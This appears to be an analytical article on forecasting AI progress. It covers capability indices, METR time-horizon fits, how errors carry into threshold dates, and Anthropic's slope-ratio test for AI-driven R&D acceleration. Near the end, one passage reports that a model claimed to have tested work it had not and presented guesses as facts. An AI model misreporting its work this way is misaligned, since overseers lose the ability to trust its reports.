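Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, the first of which came out in September 2024. Its own figures suggest that this is only part of the explanation, because progress also sped up among the models it classes as non-reasoning. Their top score rose by 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, then by 10 points in less than 11 months, up to GPT-4.5. However, GPT-4's score has an interval more than nine points wide, and if the score is too high, progress among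 these models may not have sped up.

### Did the tests change instead?

A rival explanation is that the tests became more sensitive to progress. Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, as developers began to train models for these skills. Benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older ones. If the general axis came to give more weight to faster-improving skills, the index would accelerate even if progress in each skill did not.

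The fit allows for steeper slopes, so they would cause this problem only if it didn't allow for them enough. Suppose ability rises by one unit a year, and the log-odds of success rise by 1 a year on old benchmarks and 1.5 on new ones.

| Slope the fit gives the new benchmarks | Apparent growth on the new benchmarks |
|---|---|
| 1.5 (correct) | 1.0 units a year |
| 1.25 | 1.2 units a year |
| 1.0 (same as the old ones) | 1.5 units a year |

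Both versions of the index pull slopes towards common or smaller values, and removing this pull from the original method widens the gap between old and new benchmarks. The rival explanation is therefore plausible, but it requires the fitted slopes to be far off. The fit already treats new benchmarks as 1.5 times as steep as old ones, and they would actually have to be about 2.8 times as steep to produce the entire speed-up of 1.85 times.

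METR's original suite similarly combines two kinds of task. Single-step tasks make up roughly the easiest quarter of the total score, and longer software tasks make up most of the rest. A long task resembles a chain of short steps, so small gains in reliability add up. If a model's success rate per step rises from 95 to 97.5 percent, its log-odds of success rise by 0.7 on a single-step task but by 1.0 on a 20-step task (a success rate of 36 percent rising to 60 percent). Steady progress could then look faster once models move on to the longer tasks.

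The timing fits poorly, though. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, which corresponds to a score of roughly 34 percent in the earlier table, so the frontier had passed the join about a year before the break. A quiet year after GPT-4 could have made the break appear later than it was, but the join doesn't explain why that year was quiet.

Epoch AI checked four measures for an acceleration and found one in the first three: the index, METR's horizons, a scale built from several mathematics benchmarks, and a scale built from WeirdML. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML showed no acceleration because it allows only five attempts and no outside tools, unlike the tasks developers have been training models on. The rival explanation predicts the same result, because WeirdML is a single suite rather than several benchmarks joined together. The mathematics scale, by contrast, combines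 one benchmark from before 2024 with newer ones that have steeper slopes. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might not be detectable in its data.

### How to tell the explanations apart

One test would be to refit the index using only old and new benchmarks with similar slopes. If the break remained, sharper benchmarks could not be the cause. Forcing all slopes to be equal would make the problem worse, as the last row of the table above shows, because every sharper benchmark would then appear as faster progress.

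Researchers could also run models from 2022 to 2026 on one new suite that covers the whole range of difficulty, rather than joining separate suites. A real acceleration should appear in those results too. Epoch AI says the main limit on its analysis is the shortage of benchmarks that span enough generations of models.

The best check for time horizons would be to measure them on several independent suites with different spreads of task length. If horizons grow exponentially, raw scores should rise steadily on a suite with task lengths spaced evenly in log time and accelerate on one with lengths spaced evenly in hours. Taking the logarithm of the horizons would then give a straight trend on both suites, even though their raw scores followed different curves. That result would be hard to explain as an accident of how METR chose its tasks.

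The most demanding test is to freeze the scale, extend the trend and predict raw scores on items that weren't used to build the scale. A transform that only straightened the trend in past data would have no particular advantage in this test. Comparing such forecasts fairly requires measuring their errors in the same unit, such as percentage points on the new items, because an error of two index points isn't comparable to an error of two percentage points.

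### Forecasts on raw and transformed scales

Published comparisons don't yet show whether straight trends come from the transform. Epoch AI fitted eight growth curves to each of its four measures using only the earlier models, predicted the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated this. On the three measures where progress sped up, separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. But Epoch AI fitted every curve on a transformed scale, so the test compares shapes of growth, not raw scores with transformed ones. The split into two kinds of model also benefits from hindsight, because a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known that a second line was about to begin.

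Ho and colleagues compared how well their ability scale and the log-odds of GPQA Diamond scores predict time horizons. Ability explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, and GPQA explained 75 percent. FrontierMath explained 97 percent, but with only about ten models. The difference between ability and GPQA suggests that combining benchmarks helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the transform because both predictors were already transformed. Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts through a general score, described earlier, likewise tested whether an intermediate step helps.

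A straight line on a transformed scale can still miss a change of pace. A line fitted to Ho and colleagues' scale in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Ho and colleagues chose that date, just as reasoning models were arriving, to make the test as hard as possible. Epoch AI's more recent line, fitted to record-setting models released up to June 2026, predicts a score of 165.3 for a record-setting model released on 3 September, with a 90 percent interval of 162.0 to 170.8. That interval is almost nine points wide, or more than seven months of progress at 14 points a year, for a date less than three months after the last model in the fit.

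METR's results are enough for a very small direct comparison. A straight line through the scores of o1-preview, o1 and o3, and another through their time horizons, can each be extended to predict the result for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025.

| Scale | Forecast | Actual | Error in doublings of the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 81% | 75% | about 1 |
| Logarithm of horizon | 6 hours 25 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes | 0.4 |

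Both forecasts were too high, but the raw one missed by more than twice as much, which is mildly encouraging for the transform. The difference could easily be luck, though, because each line has only three points and METR's 95 percent interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

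## From a trend on the scale to a threshold date

Even if the trend stays straight, a forecaster can't get a date from it without placing the threshold on the same scale. Suppose the best model has an index value of 150, the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and the forecaster believes that a dangerous capability appears at 160. The frontier would reach that threshold in 10/14 of a year, or about 8.6 months.

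Errors enter this calculation at every stage. The choice of items affects each ability estimate, and a faulty link between suites shifts all later estimates. The slope of the fitted trend also has an error, and the forecaster may be unsure where the threshold lies. The table gives invented sizes for these errors.

| Source of error | Typical size | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of items and ability estimate | 2 points | 1.7 months |
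| Link between suites | 2 points | 1.7 months |
| Slope of the trend | 2 points a year | 1.2 months |
| Position of the threshold | 5 points | 4.3 months |
| All four, if independent | – | 5.1 months |

If growth is between 12 and 16 points a year, the wait is between 0.63 and 0.83 years. If growth is exactly 14 but the threshold is 5 points higher or lower, the wait changes by 0.36 years. Measuring growth perfectly would cut the total error only from 5.1 months to 4.9, while placing the threshold perfectly would cut it to 2.7. Uncertainty about growth matters more for distant thresholds, but here the threshold would have to be 35 points away, or two and a half years, for it to matter as much as uncertainty about the threshold.

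### Why each draw must stay whole

The errors in the table are usually not independent, so with a Bayesian fit, the forecaster should fit the trend and find the crossing date separately within each draw, then look at the spread of the dates. Here are three invented draws from an index that fixes an older model at 130.

| Draw | Best model | Threshold | Growth per year | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
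| 1 | 148 | 157 | 12.6 | 8.6 months |
| 2 | 150 | 160 | 14.0 | 8.6 months |
| 3 | 152 | 163 | 15.4 | 8.6 months |

The draws differ in the size of a unit, but this changes the gap and the growth by the same factor, so the date stays the same. A forecaster who took the range of each column separately might combine a best model at 148, a threshold at 163 and growth of 12.6, which gives 14 months. The opposite extremes give four months, but no draw contains either combination.

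Related errors can also widen the range. If a policy fixes the threshold at an index value of 160, it no longer stretches with the other values, and the same three draws give waits of 11.4, 8.6 and 6.2 months.

Averaging the growth rate before calculating the wait also causes an error. If growth is equally likely to be 7 or 21 points a year, the average is 14, which implies a wait of 8.6 months to close a 10-point gap. But the two possible waits are 17.1 and 5.7 months, which average 11.4. In some draws the trend may never reach the threshold, leaving no date to average, so it is safer to report the share of draws that cross by each date.

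Adding models to the trend reduces only the errors that differ from model to model. If 12 models have independent errors of 3 points each, the error in their average is 0.9 points, but if the same flaw makes every model's score 3 points too high, the average is 3 points too high however many models are included. A suite whose tasks happen to suit AI might double every model's measured time horizon. The forecast date for a one-month horizon would then be one doubling time too early, or about four months at the recent pace. A shared error cancels only if it moves the threshold by the same amount, as it might if the threshold were the difficulty of another task in the same suite.

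### Four growth curves for the same results

These examples assume that ability keeps rising in a straight line. The blog post *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026) tests that assumption with METR's Time Horizon 1.1 data, which covers models up to GPT-5.2. It uses a Bayesian version of item response theory in which a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus random variation specific to each task. It models ability over time with one of four curves.

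A linear rise in ability makes horizons grow exponentially. A quadratic rise makes them grow faster than exponentially, a power law can make them grow faster or slower, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fit about equally well, since their scores on a standard test of predicting left-out results differ by no more than about six points and their predicted chances of success are almost equally accurate. But they give very different dates for reaching long horizons at 50 percent success.

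| Growth in ability | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

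The 125-year horizon comes from a forecast by AI Futures, which uses it as the requirement for an automated coder. Going from a one-month horizon to a 125-year one takes 10.6 doublings. At the linear model's doubling time of 4.3 months (95 percent interval 3.7 to 5.1), those doublings take almost four years, as in the first row. The linear and quadratic dates are ten months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for the 125-year one.

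Each interval depends on its curve being the right one. Since the data barely favour any of the curves, the forecaster has to choose their weights. Weighting the three curves that reach the 125-year horizon equally gives an average date of around the end of 2030 for reaching it. Giving the saturating curve a quarter of the weight leaves almost a one in four chance that models never reach it. The post also includes a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, but the data hardly changed the range of dates assumed at the start.

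A METR researcher replied that results going back to GPT-2 in 2019 would probably favour the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law. When the post's author added the older models, the four fits' scores became even closer, at most about three points apart. The longer series has a kink that no single smooth curve follows well, so this comparison is a weak test of the future path. The post acknowledges that its intervals, like METR's, are too narrow because they treat the human working times as exact.

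### Two meanings of an 80 percent horizon

The post defines an 80 percent horizon in two ways. The typical horizon is the task length at which a model has an 80 percent chance of passing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal horizon is the length at which it has an 80 percent chance of passing a randomly chosen task of that length. The two differ because tasks of equal length vary in difficulty. In the post's fit, a task one standard deviation harder than average is as difficult as a task 4.7 times as long.

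Suppose a third of the tasks of a given length are easy, a third average and a third hard, with each level 3 log-odds harder than the one before. A model that passes 80 percent of the average tasks passes 99 percent of the easy ones and 17 percent of the hard ones, or 65 percent overall. The overall rate is lower than 80 percent because the pass rate is only 19 points higher on the easy tasks but 63 points lower on the hard ones. The tasks would have to be shorter for the model to pass 80 percent overall. If the model passes 50 percent of the average tasks, these differences cancel, so the two definitions agree.

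| Model | METR's 80 percent horizon | Typical | Marginal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 minutes | 21 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Latest model, probably Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 minutes | 110 minutes | 5 minutes |

The marginal horizon is more useful than the typical horizon for predicting success on a new task. The post originally claimed that METR reports typical horizons and so overstates what models can do at 80 percent success by roughly a factor of ten. The METR researcher answered that METR's method is closer to the marginal definition, because it fits each curve to the results on all tasks, easy and hard. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the fitted curve already reflects the variation among tasks. The author then withdrew the claim about typical horizons but still doubted that METR's horizons are marginal.

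METR's side seems to have the better argument, because this variation flattens the fitted curve, which already shortens METR's 80 percent horizons. A single logistic curve may capture that effect imperfectly, but that is no reason to expect a tenfold error.

The statistician had also built a Bayesian model that uses the marginal definition. On the older Time Horizon 1.0 data, its 80 percent horizons for recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's. The results probably disagree because the post measures variation in difficulty using all tasks, including those whose lengths are only experts' estimates. Errors in those estimates make tasks of equal length look more varied in difficulty than they are. The statistician's model calculates horizons only for tasks that people have completed.

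Doubling METR's value for Opus 4.5 would give 84 minutes, about 17 times the post's marginal figure. That gap is four doublings, or nearly a year and a half of progress, even though both analyses use the same definition. Here are the post's average crossing dates at 80 percent success.

| Growth in ability | One month, typical | One month, marginal | 125 years, typical | 125 years, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
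| Linear | February 2029 | October 2030 | December 2032 | August 2034 |
| Quadratic | February 2028 | January 2029 | February 2030 | December 2030 |
| Power law | April 2028 | June 2029 | September 2030 | September 2031 |

With linear growth, the marginal definition delays both crossings by 20 months, because it lowers every model's horizon by the same factor. With accelerating growth the delay is only 10 to 14 months, since models make up the difference faster.

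### Converting ability into hours

Forecasters can also extend a general ability scale and convert the result into a time horizon. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula, where C is ability on their original scale:

horizon = exp(3.69·C − 4.58)

The result is in minutes. For example, GPT-5's ability of 2.65 gives 181 minutes, or about three hours. C was expected to reach about 4.4 by October 2028, with a horizon of 17 weeks (95 percent interval 2.6 to 30 weeks). The table converts several values of C into weeks.

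| C | Calendar weeks (168 hours) | Working weeks (40 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2.6 | 11 |
| 4.3 | 8 | 33 |
| 4.4 | 11 | 48 |
| 4.5 | 17 | 70 |
| 4.66 | 30 | 125 |

The interval fits only if its weeks are calendar weeks. METR measures working time, so a person would need about 70 normal working weeks for a task of that length. A reader who took the forecast to mean 17 working weeks would underestimate the task length by a factor of 4.2, or about two doublings.

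The central estimate is also sensitive to rounding. An ability of 4.4 gives a horizon of 11 calendar weeks, and 17 weeks requires about 4.5. Starting from GPT-5 and adding three years of growth at 0.55 units a year gives 4.3, or 8 weeks. An error of 0.1 in C changes the horizon by a factor of 1.45, and an error of 0.5 changes it by a factor of more than six.

The ends of the range match growth from GPT-5's ability at 0.45 and 0.67 units a year, the two ends of the slope's confidence interval. The range therefore seems to leave out errors in the formula itself. The formula left 15 percent of the variation in horizons unexplained. If horizons in that data had a standard deviation of three doublings, the typical error for each model would be 1.2 doublings, or about five months of progress.

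The paper also gives two different doubling times for the horizon, about five months in the main text and four in a footnote. The footnote is right for growth of 0.55 units a year, which multiplies the horizon by 7.6 annually and doubles it every 4.1 months. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, so using five months instead of 4.1 makes the projected date almost seven months later.

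GPT-6 Astra, a later model, provides a rough check of the formula. Its index value of 166 corresponds to a C of about 3.2 or 3.3, depending on which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixes the scale. The formula gives a horizon of 22 to 36 hours, not far from the working week in the second-hand report. This is encouraging, but Epoch AI and METR have both changed their methods since Ho and colleagues fitted the formula.

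### Anthropic's slope ratio

A developer can avoid some of these conversions by judging progress on the scale itself. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably caused by the automation of AI research. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace that it can attribute to AI. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a report published with the model), Anthropic began to track the pace with the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

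The AECI combines results for about 300 models on hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the models come from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the internal and public results, so AECI values are not comparable with Epoch AI's. Like Ho and colleagues, Anthropic fits two straight lines to its record-setting models and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

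For Mythos Preview the ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where Anthropic placed the break between the lines. One unusually good model can produce a range this wide. Anthropic put Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend that had risen by 13.6 points a year. For a model that far above the trend, the ratio is 3.6 if the later line starts on the trend two months before the model, and 1.6 if it starts eight months before.

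Anthropic concluded that the jump did not meet its threshold. Staff attributed the main advances to human research, and any AI help would have come from earlier models, not Mythos Preview. Staff also reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic estimated that this sped up overall progress by less than a factor of two, partly because researchers still need computing power to test ideas. The evidence about who made the advances is the most direct, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic kept the details private.

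It was also unclear whether Mythos Preview was a single jump or the start of faster growth, a question that *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises about the same results. After a single jump, later models would stay about the same distance above the old trend, while with faster growth each would be further above it. In June, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 was about as far above the trend as Mythos Preview had been. In September, it found the same for Claude Mythos 5.1 and described the jump as a one-time event.

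The measurements were too imprecise to settle this quickly. Mythos 5.1 scored 161.98, with an interval of 158.20 to 169.00, which covers more than nine months of progress at the old rate. A refit had also lowered Mythos 5's score from 161.29 to 159.46 since June. If growth doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, a model released three months later would be only 3.5 points above the old trend, well within that margin of error. Anthropic warned that its indicators would be slow to show a very recent acceleration.

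In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) added evidence from inside the company, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR also concluded that AI caused most of the acceleration.

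The data included unreleased models. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump could explain the public models' results, but adding the internal models raised the ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation hard to maintain. Later models are the right evidence for separating the two explanations, but a change of 0.2 is small compared with the interval. Three of the internal models finished training between July and October, so a trend fitted to public release dates would have put these advances later than they happened.

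*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold. The company based the decision on its overall pace and what it expected of future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Seven weeks before the filing, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic, 2026) stated that the company had still seen no sustained doubling caused by AI. A forecaster predicting when Anthropic would declare the threshold met therefore had to predict the company's judgement as well as its index.

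Changing the units leaves the slope ratio the same, but a nonlinear rescaling can change it. Suppose an index rises from 130 to 150 in two years, then from 150 to 190 in the next two, so the ratio is 2. If each value x is replaced with log₂(x − 110), the values become 4.3, 5.3 and 6.3, and the ratio is 1. A sharp break would still show after such a rescaling, but Anthropic's lines cover many months on each side. A rule that requires the pace to double therefore depends on the index being an interval scale.

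### Thresholds stated as real outcomes

A model also meets the threshold in Anthropic's policy if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, a condition that does not mention pace. It does not imply any particular index value either, so the forecaster needs separate evidence about how high a model must score to do that work.

Anthropic's experience with automated research tasks shows how hard it is to place the threshold. The company set each task's pass mark by how long people would need to match the result. Failing the tasks would have shown that a model was not close to the threshold, but passing them didn't prove that it could replace researchers. In one task, speeding up the training of a small language model more than fourfold counted as four to eight hours of human work. Mythos 5 sped it up about 70-fold. It exceeded the highest human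 standard on all but one of the tasks, yet in daily use it still presented guesses as facts and claimed to have tested work that it had not. A forecaster who had placed the threshold at those pass marks would have predicted too early a date.

Anthropic has since developed CoBench, in which a model must find the causes of technical problems that the company's engineers have already solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score at least 85 percent, and possibly much more. The date when a model reaches 85 percent would therefore be only the earliest plausible date for such a replacement.

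Even that score is hard to place on an ability scale without knowing CoBench's slope. If the test were as steep as ARC-AGI, a score of 85 percent would be 8 points above the test's difficulty. With WeirdML's shallower slope, it would be 22 points above. The difference is almost a year of progress at 14 points a year.

The policy can also change after a forecast is made. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* listed an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to the company's policy. Forecasts made for the old wording would then need a new position for the threshold on the scale, even if the trend had not changed.

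When the threshold's position on the scale is uncertain, a forecaster can assign a probability to each level of ability instead of choosing one value. The invented forecast at the start of this section had an average wait of 8.6 months and a total error of 5.1 months. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 10 percent chance that a model crosses the threshold within about two months. A developer that wants to be 90 percent sure its safeguards are ready in time has to finish them by then, more than six months before the central date.
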